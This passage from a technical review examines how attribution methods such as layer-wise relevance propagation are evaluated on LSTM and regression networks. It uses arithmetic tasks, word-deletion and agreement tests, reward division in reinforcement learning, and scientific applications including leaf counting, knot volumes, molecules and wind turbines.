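The table shows how closely the relevances correlated with the two numbers, and what share of the total absolute relevance fell on the two steps that mattered. For subtraction, the correlations should be 1 and −1.

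| Method | Addition: correlation with $n_a$ and $n_b$ | Addition: share on the two steps | Subtraction: correlation with $n_a$ and $n_b$ | Subtraction: share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, by absolute size | 0.07 and 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 and −0.23 | 15% |
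| LRP, equal | 0.29 and 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| Input×Gradient | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |

Only Input×Gradient and the rule that gives all relevance to the signal passed both tests. On subtraction, the proportional rule and the rule by absolute size put no more than about 15% of the relevance on the two steps that matter, which is what spreading it evenly over 13 or 14 steps would give.

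The proportional rule did just as poorly at assigning the right amounts of relevance. Arras and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between the network's output and the summed relevance of the two steps. For addition, it was 0.000002 when the signal received all the relevance and 1.3 under the proportional rule, slightly worse than the score of about 1.2 from assigning zero to both steps. The proportional rule put 82% of the inputs' absolute relevance on steps that the network was supposed to ignore, and biases inside the LSTM may have absorbed more relevance.

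Subtraction is harder than addition because the order matters. An LSTM can add two numbers without tracking which came first, but to subtract them it has to track the order, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed because the training data included no sequences with only one relevant number. They attribute contextual decomposition's failure to gates that are almost fully open or shut, where the method's linear approximation becomes inaccurate.

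The test cannot detect every error. An explanation that assigned $n_a - 0.75$ and $0.75 - n_b$ would have perfect correlations and the right total. These contributions are correct if the baseline input contains 0.75, the average in the subtraction task, in both places. The reference value is zero both with this baseline and with a baseline of zeros, so the test cannot determine which baseline input an explanation implies. Both tasks are also linear. Arras and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems.

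### When the gates store information

Arras and colleagues report the same comparison of gate rules in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* and add a limitation. The signal rule gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that a larger LSTM also stores the numbers in its gates, which receive no relevance under this rule. The same can happen when the task is addition and all the numbers are positive.

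A simple game in the same paper shows how much this rule can miss. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The agent receives its whole reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict this reward. The network learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag, and used this to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins.

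The rule that gave all relevance to the signal assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although the coins were worthless without it. The proportional and equal rules assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. A small amount of relevance remained trapped at the input gate of the first step.

The rules that failed in the arithmetic tests therefore gave the more useful explanation here. Arras and colleagues illustrate this with individual sequences and give no score over many games, so the evidence is weaker than the arithmetic results. The examples do confirm that the objection to the signal rule applies to a trained network. Which rule works better depends on what the trained network stores in its gates, and a user cannot tell this from the architecture. A user can check an explanation by removing an input that has zero relevance. If the output changes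 a lot, the explanation has missed something.

### Deleting words

Removing inputs is also the usual test when the correct explanation is unknown, as with language. In their 2017 study of film reviews, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences by setting the words' input vectors to zero. An LSTM sorted the sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy.

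For sentences the LSTM had graded correctly, the researchers deleted the words with the highest relevance first, which should lower accuracy. For sentences it had graded wrongly, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, which should raise accuracy by removing evidence against the true grade. In both cases, deleting words in the order given by LRP changed accuracy more than using squared gradients or deleting words at random. On the wrongly graded sentences, squared gradients did worse than random deletion. Squared gradients cannot be negative, so their lowest scores mark words that hardly matter instead of words that count against the true grade.

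Arras and colleagues also tried the version of LRP that redistributes the bias's and stabiliser's shares of relevance to the inputs. This version conserves relevance exactly but did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so better conservation evidently does not guarantee a better ranking of words.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues repeated the experiment with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. They rescaled the changes in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100. Occlusion scores each word by how much removing it changes the predicted probability.

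| Method | Highest relevance first | Lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, by absolute size | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal | −3 | 3 |
| Input×Gradient | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, change in score | 96 | 50 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it works almost the same way as the test does. It needs a separate run of the network for every word, while LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass and does nearly as well on the correctly graded sentences. The gap on the wrongly graded sentences may exist because a probability depends on the scores of all five grades, whereas LRP explained only one score.

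Of the gate rules, only the signal rule does well in both word deletion and arithmetic. Among the other methods, contextual decomposition and occlusion rank words well but fail at subtraction, while Input×Gradient passes both arithmetic tasks but ranks words less well. Like pixel-flipping, deletion tests only the order of the relevances, not their amounts.

Deletion can show which words a classifier depends on if the words act separately. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", one of them may be enough for the classification, so deleting either one alone might change nothing. Deleting a word can also produce a sentence unlike any in the training data. Accuracy may then drop because the word was important evidence or because the network performs poorly on broken sentences. Random deletion only partly controls for this, because losing a verb usually damages a sentence more than losing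 an adverb.

Discarding a word also removes one iteration from the run. Arras and colleagues discarded words in 2019, but they got similar results when they instead set the words' vectors to zero, which keeps the number of iterations the same. The lost iterations therefore probably had little effect in this experiment.

### Tests that keep sentences intact

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) raised the objection about broken sentences and designed two tests that avoid them.

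In the hybrid-document test, sentences from many documents were shuffled and joined in groups of ten, and a network classified each resulting document. If the network assigns a document to the topic "electronics", the word with the highest relevance should come from a sentence that was originally in an electronics document. The test used positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

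For the agreement test, a network read a sentence from Wikipedia up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the next verb must be singular because of "link", so "link" should have the highest relevance. The subject can be far from the verb, so this tests whether relevance reaches back over many iterations.

Poerner and colleagues tested familiar methods as well as DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but distributes the amount by which the output differs from the output for a baseline input. They also introduced LIMSSE, which runs the network on 3,000 snippets of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. For both LRP and DeepLIFT, they gave no relevance to the gates. The table shows how often each method's top word was correct for the LSTMs.

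| Method | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Occlusion of single words | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| Integrated Gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% |
| Input×Gradient | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |

The Yelp scores are less informative than they seem, because a random word was correct 70% of the time. In the agreement test, always choosing the word directly before the verb would have been right 66% of the time. LIMSSE scored only slightly higher, as expected for a method that processes at most six words at once. LRP and DeepLIFT did well throughout.

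On the newsgroup posts, LRP and Input×Gradient both scored 89% for a convolutional network with ReLUs, but for the LSTM, LRP scored 79% and Input×Gradient 59%. This fits the theory, since the two methods are equivalent only in ReLU networks. The arithmetic task could not show a difference between the two methods.

Both tests rest on assumptions that sometimes fail. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is a good sign that the verb is plural. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the percentages. They also explain why human judgement is a poor standard. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network can reasonably use it as a clue even though no person would mark it as relevant.

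The agreement test also covered the networks' mistakes. When the LSTM predicted the wrong form of the verb, the word LRP ranked highest was a noun that matched the wrong prediction in 52% of cases, compared with 12% for a random word. LRP can often point to a word that may have misled the network. But both tests use only the top-ranked word, so an explanation could pass them even if the amounts of relevance it assigned were badly wrong.

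### Dividing a reward among the steps of an episode

Amounts also matter in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. If the reward comes only at the end of an episode, such as a game, it is hard to tell which actions earned it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward from its states and actions. They then divided this prediction among the steps, and the agent learned from the shares as if they were immediate rewards.

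They considered LRP and Integrated Gradients for the division, but their main experiments used a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the total after every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the prediction starts at 0 and is 0, 8, 8 and 10 after the next four steps. The steps then receive 0, 8, 0 and 2, which add up to the final prediction.

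Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred to use the change in prediction because it depends only on the steps so far. LRP and Integrated Gradients use the whole sequence, so a step's share of the reward depends on what happened afterwards. The same action in the same situation could then earn different rewards in different episodes, which adds noise to the agent's learning. The program can also compute the change in prediction while the game is still running.

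The two kinds of share also have different meanings. Suppose picking up a key guarantees that the agent will open a door and earn 10 points. If the predictions are accurate, picking up the key receives all 10 points and opening the door receives none, because opening it no longer changes the expected total. LRP divides the final prediction according to what the LSTM used, so it may credit opening the door instead.

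If the last state of a game shows everything the agent has achieved, an LSTM can predict the total reward from that state and ignore the rest of the episode. A faithful explanation of the prediction can then miss the action that caused the reward. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the differences between successive states. For Atari games, they used the current frame and the difference between two frames.

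They gave LRP only a minor role, using it in an additional experiment with two states, "charged" and "discharged", where an LSTM with five memory cells supplied the shares. They also warned that giving no relevance to gates may lead to inconsistencies. The moneybag game applies the same idea, but Arras and colleagues did not measure how well an agent would learn from the relevances.

In the artificial tasks, the settings determined the length of an episode, but an Atari episode ended when the player lost a life or after 108,000 frames, so lengths varied widely. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained the LSTM on chunks of 512 steps and treated the start of each chunk as the start of an episode. If an episode ended within a chunk, they reset the LSTM's state so that no reward could pass from one episode to another. If the chunk ended before the episode did, they used a separate estimate of the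 reward still to come. Using chunks limits the number of iterations but does not test whether the shares would be the same in a longer or shorter run.

The agent learned much faster in the artificial tasks. In one with a delay of 25 steps, it needed about 1,200 episodes, compared with 454,000 for an established method called SARSA(λ). Across 52 Atari games, it beat the comparison agent's final score in 29 and fell short in 23. These agents are now of historical interest, and their scores are only indirect evidence about attribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that dividing up the reward does not change which strategy is best, as long as each episode's total stays the same. They ensured this by adding the difference between the actual and predicted totals at the end of the episode. A poor division can therefore slow learning without changing the best strategy, so an agent may succeed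 even if many of the shares are wrong.

### Recent tests and the number of iterations

Work from 2026 largely continues these approaches. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) ranks inputs by relevance and perturbs them, much like the deletion tests, and LRP scored highest on every architecture. Those models are transformers, so the result does not apply to recurrent networks.

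Two other papers study networks that keep a memory of contacts over time. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) applies LRP to a tree of the connections behind a prediction. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) contains Xiong and colleagues' epidemic test. Like the arithmetic task, the epidemic test has a known answer, but it checks only which contacts matter, not how much each contributed.

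None of these studies ran a network for different numbers of iterations on the same input and compared the relevances of the input features. In the arithmetic task, the test sequences were longer than the training sequences, but each sequence contained different numbers. Kaissis and colleagues ran a looped chat model for 2 to 16 iterations, but they measured the influence of training examples.

The Lorenz system would be a good basis for such a test. Higgs and colleagues trained their network to forecast 0.25 time units ahead and applied it once. Feeding its output back in would give forecasts for 0.5, 0.75 and so on from the same starting state, and the equations would provide a reference for each. Higgs and colleagues note that errors can build up over repeated forecasts and affect the explanations too. The correct explanation would also change with every iteration, because each iteration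 forecasts a different quantity.

A looped network whose output has settled would allow a cleaner comparison. One could run it for 5, 10 and 20 iterations on a small input and compute the relevances and exact Shapley values for each run. If only the relevances changed, the change would come from the propagation rule. If both changed, the network would be using the input differently.

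## What regression explanations have shown in scientific and image applications

Researchers who explain a working regression network usually have no correct relevances to compare their results with. They can still test what an explanation implies, for example by editing the input and running the network again, or by retraining the network on only the high-relevance features. Only some published applications include such a test.

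### Counting leaves

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting* (Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris, 2019) applied LRP to a network that counts leaves in photographs of Arabidopsis and tobacco plants. The network was VGG-16, a common image classifier, with its last layers replaced so that it output a single number. Its count was exactly right for 41% of the images and off by 0.74 leaves on average. The paper used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which keeps opposing evidence, and set no reference value. None is needed, because a count of zero means there are no leaves.

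Most of the relevance fell on the edges of the leaf blades, with little on the soil, leaf centres or stalks. This pattern calls for caution because a propagation rule alone can produce it, as in the test with circular and square frames.

To test their finding, Dobrescu and colleagues edited a photograph of a plant with nine leaves. The count stayed at nine when they replaced the centres of several leaves with soil, and again when they removed several stalks. It rose to ten when they pasted in a leaf that did not touch the plant. In another photograph, covering one leaf with a black box lowered the count from 13 to 12. These results do not depend on LRP, and they agree with the maps. However, they come from single images, and none of the edits removed the edges but left the centres, which would have been the most direct test.

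One check contradicted the LRP maps. In the last convolutional layer, the maps showed a signal along the top row that had nothing to do with the plant. Setting this row to zero in all images barely changed the mean squared error, from 1.20 to 1.19, while keeping only this row made the network undercount by nearly ten leaves on average. The row's positive and negative contributions may have cancelled out, which the alpha-beta rule can hide because it handles them separately.

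Dobrescu and colleagues also noticed that about 40% of the neurons in the upper layers were mostly inactive, whatever the image. They halved two of these layers, cutting the network's parameters from 57 million to 36 million, and retrained it. The mean squared error rose from 1.20 to 1.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Because the output is a count, one could also test the amount of relevance. For a plant with nine leaves, the relevances should add up to about nine, with about one in each leaf. Dobrescu and colleagues report no such sums, so their evidence covers the location of the relevance but not its amount.

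### A formula for the volume of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural hyperbolic geometry with a finite volume. This volume and the Jones polynomial are both properties of the knot. An earlier neural network had predicted the volume from the Jones polynomial with an average error of about 2.5%. That error is close to the lowest possible, since knots that share a Jones polynomial typically differ in volume by about 3%. Nobody knew what function the network had learned.

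In *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, Craven, Jejjala and Kar applied LRP to networks trained on the values of each knot's polynomial at evenly spaced points on the complex unit circle. They divided each neuron's bias equally among the neurons in the layer below, so the inputs' relevance fractions added up to one.

The same few points had high relevance for many knots. The researchers then trained new networks on only these points. The table shows four of their eighteen experiments.

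| Points supplied | Points kept | Error with all points | Error with the kept points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.48% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.94% | 3% |
| 7 | 3 | 3.51% | 4.39% |
| 12 | 4 | 2.79% | 2.4% |

Each error comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. Dropping points raised the error by more than half a percentage point in only one of the eighteen experiments, shown in the third row.

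Further tests showed that the network needed only the absolute value of the polynomial, $|J|$, at such a point. When the researchers plotted this value against the volume, the curve looked like a logarithm. Fitting one gave

$$V \approx 6.20\,\ln\!\big(|J(e^{3\pi i/4})| + 6.77\big) - 0.94 .$$

The formula's average error is 2.86% over the 1.7 million hyperbolic knots with up to 16 crossings. Always guessing the average volume gives an error of 11.97%. A formula of the same form that uses the previously studied point −1 gives 6.16%.

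The researchers also fitted the formula at angles from 0 to $\pi$. The best angle was 2.3 radians, with an error of 2.83%. This is close to the point that LRP had helped them find, at $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36 radians. Few applications of LRP have a check this good, because the fits used neither the network nor any propagation rule.

The formula fails for simple knots, as anyone can check by hand. The figure-eight knot, the simplest hyperbolic knot, has the Jones polynomial $q^2 - q + 1 - q^{-1} + q^{-2}$. Its value at the chosen point is $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41, so the formula gives a volume of 12.8. The actual volume is about 2.03. The formula cannot give a volume below 10.9 for any knot. This barely affects the average error because more than 80% of the knots in the data have 16 crossings, and most of those have much larger volumes. The researchers offer no proof or sharp error bounds.

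LRP contributed a shortlist of inputs to the discovery. This only required it to rank the inputs correctly, and the relevance fractions do not appear in the formula. Other sets of points produced different shortlists with similar errors, so the chosen point is one of several that work.

### Faces and molecules explained against reference values

Letzgus and colleagues tried their two methods, restructuring and retraining, on larger networks. They restructured a network trained to estimate age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. They then explained its estimates for people aged 1, 50 and 96 relative to reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years.

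The 96-year-old's whole face had positive relevance relative to 10 years, but relative to 80 years the relevance lay mainly around the eyes. The 50-year-old's face showed no strong relevance relative to 40 years, and Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the network found nothing unusual for that age group. But the relevances should add up to roughly the predicted age minus 40, so the map could also mean that several years are spread thinly over many pixels.

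The baby was wearing a hat, which gained relevance as the reference value rose. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may treat the hat like white hair. Recolouring the hat would test this, but they do not report doing so. The baby was younger than all three reference values, so these maps rely on the modified flooding formula, which the comparisons with Shapley values did not cover. The three faces illustrate the questions a user can ask, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are correct.

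The other network, SchNet, predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Letzgus and colleagues explained it with GNN-LRP, an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to paths along a molecule's atoms and bonds. Chemists expect the bonds to account for most of the energy, and a double bond for more than a single one. But with a reference value of zero, much of the relevance went to the atoms, and the bonds were hard to tell apart.

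Letzgus and colleagues therefore retrained the network relative to the mean energy per atom, which they computed from molecules with only single bonds. In the new map for paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out, and the single bonds received little relevance.

They also averaged the relevances over 100 molecules. In both networks, a bond's relevance rose with its order. SchNet receives the atoms' types and positions but not the bond orders, so this agreement with chemistry is informative. The agreement also means the new reference value made the pattern easier to see but did not create it.

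Another experiment is harder to interpret because it compares two models as well as two reference values. When Letzgus and colleagues stretched the bond between a carbon and an oxygen atom by 0.4 ångströms, the retrained network's relevance around that bond fell sharply and partly turned negative, while the original network's map hardly changed. But the retrained network also predicted a larger energy change (2.46 against 1.45 electronvolts). Its relevances have to reflect that larger change, which may partly explain why its map is clearer. A quantum-chemical calculation for the stretched molecule could show which prediction is more accurate.

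### Wind turbines and a physical baseline

Power curve models predict a wind turbine's output from the wind speed and other conditions. These models have so few inputs that researchers can explain them with Shapley values instead of LRP, but researchers still have to choose a reference.

Letzgus and Müller (2023), in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, used two years of data from four 2-megawatt turbines to model power output from wind speed, air density and turbulence. They also built a physical baseline from the manufacturer's power curve, with standard corrections for air density and turbulence. They computed Shapley values for both kinds of model and measured how closely the two sets of values correlated.

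They then tested whether this agreement was useful in practice. They trained models on periods of two weeks to a year and tested each one on another full year. For models trained on three months or less, the error on held-out data from the same period correlated only weakly with the error over the test year (0.26). Agreement with the physical baseline correlated more strongly (−0.63), so models whose explanations were closer to the baseline tended to make smaller errors.

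The outcome is measured as an error in kilowatts, so this result does not depend on whether an expert finds an explanation plausible. It supports the explanations as a group more than any single one. The physical baseline is a simplification, and a model that corrects one of its faults will agree with it less. Letzgus and Müller therefore recommend rejecting models with low agreement instead of choosing the model with the highest agreement.

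Letzgus (2022), in *XAI for transparent wind turbine power curve models*, had already studied two of these turbines and found that the largest network had the lowest test error but also the lowest agreement with physics. The explanations could also differ considerably between networks with the same design and training data, only because their random starting weights differed. An engineer who wants to learn about the turbine rather than just one trained network should therefore explain several networks.

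Letzgus and Müller also compared three baseline inputs by adding known power losses from misalignment with the wind, as in the later test of XpertAI. Baselines of zero and of the average input both gave the wrong amounts. The average input already includes some misalignment, so part of the loss is counted in the baseline. The third baseline, the average weather conditions at the same wind speed with no misalignment, came much closer to the true losses.

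The researchers used this baseline to explain two measurements taken at the same wind speed. The turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than the model's standard curve in February and about 100 kilowatts less in September. The explanation attributed the September shortfall to the weather, although the reading alone looks like a sign of a fault. The turbine had been badly misaligned in February, but favourable conditions made up for the loss. The researchers could confirm this because they had added the misalignment themselves.

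### Recurrent networks in forecasting

The El Niño study checked its relevance maps against a region known in advance. Most other recurrent regression networks predict quantities that have no such region.

*Untangling the contribution of input parameters* (2022) applied LRP to a recurrent network that forecasts fine particles in the air. Higgs and colleagues report in their review that a small subset of the variables and time steps accounted for about 80% of the relevance. Retraining the network on high-relevance variables gave forecasts of comparable quality.

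The knot study used the same check, but it is weaker here because many weather variables rise and fall together, and the retained variables can stand in for the discarded ones. If sunshine and temperature are closely correlated, for example, retraining on temperature will work even if the original network relied on sunshine. Retraining on a random subset of the same size would help to show how much LRP's selection contributed. The knot researchers could go further because their shortlist led to a formula they could test directly.

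Higgs and colleagues also discuss a study by Tao and colleagues (2024) that forecast a river's daily flow. Precipitation received more relevance in a modified LSTM than in a standard one, which Higgs and colleagues interpret as a more physically meaningful relationship. They may be right, but a larger share is not always better, because rain matters more on some days than on others. The difference could also come from how the models use their gates. If one LSTM uses rainfall mainly to open a gate and the other carries it in the signal, the rule that gives gates no relevance will assign rainfall more relevance in the second, even if both depend on it equally.

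*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) describes an LSTM that predicts how soil water moves through each cell of a river catchment. The researchers computed approximate Shapley values and combined the explanations of many cells to trace how wet areas link up. They had trained the network on a physical simulation of the catchment, so the simulated flows could serve as an independent check of these links. Field measurements are rarely detailed enough for such a check.

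Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, predict how long a machine's bearings will last. Their network receives vibration signals both as a drawn curve and as a map of frequencies over time. It processes both with convolutional layers and passes the combined features to an LSTM. They extended LRP to pass relevance back through both branches, and they present the resulting explanations as a reason to trust the model.

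When a network predicts a bearing's remaining lifetime, zero is the moment of failure. An explanation relative to zero therefore shows why the bearing has any life left. A maintenance engineer is more likely to ask why it has less left than other bearings of the same age, which requires a different reference value. Explanations can also be checked against the frequencies at which a damaged part vibrates, which can be calculated from the bearing's dimensions and speed. Relevance for a short predicted lifetime should often fall on those frequencies.

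### When an explanation matches expectations

Most of the attribution studies that Higgs and colleagues reviewed rely on experts to judge whether an explanation makes physical sense. In one, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to a network that forecasts the movement of Arctic sea ice, and the relevance matched known influences such as wind. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can fit a scientist's understanding without reflecting how the model made its prediction.

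Such a match may be only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a faithful explanation would highlight the wind 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 60% of the time, perhaps because strong winds produce large input values. Someone who starts out undecided and then sees the wind highlighted should be only 60% confident that the explanation is faithful. LRP also gives users a choice of rules, and trying several and keeping the most convincing map weakens the evidence further. If three unfaithful maps each had an independent 60% chance of looking right, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. The true figure would be lower because maps of the same prediction are not independent.

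Unexpected results are less prone to this problem, since nobody was hoping to find them. However, people are good at explaining a surprise afterwards, as with the hat that resembled white hair. It helps to write down the expected pattern, and what would count against it, before computing any relevances. Letzgus and Müller's physical baseline serves much the same purpose, because it expresses the expectation as a formula that a researcher cannot adjust after seeing the result.

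Higgs and colleagues suggest looking for agreement between several explanation methods when no physical reference is available. This helps only if the methods can fail in different ways. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 and Input×Gradient always agree, so the second adds no evidence to the first.

Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion when an explanation looks implausible. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network learned something unphysical. With LRP, users often cannot tell which. In the turbine studies, the models had only three inputs, and the same Shapley calculation was used for both the networks and the physical baseline, so the large networks' poor agreement with the baseline suggested a problem with what they had learned rather than with the method.
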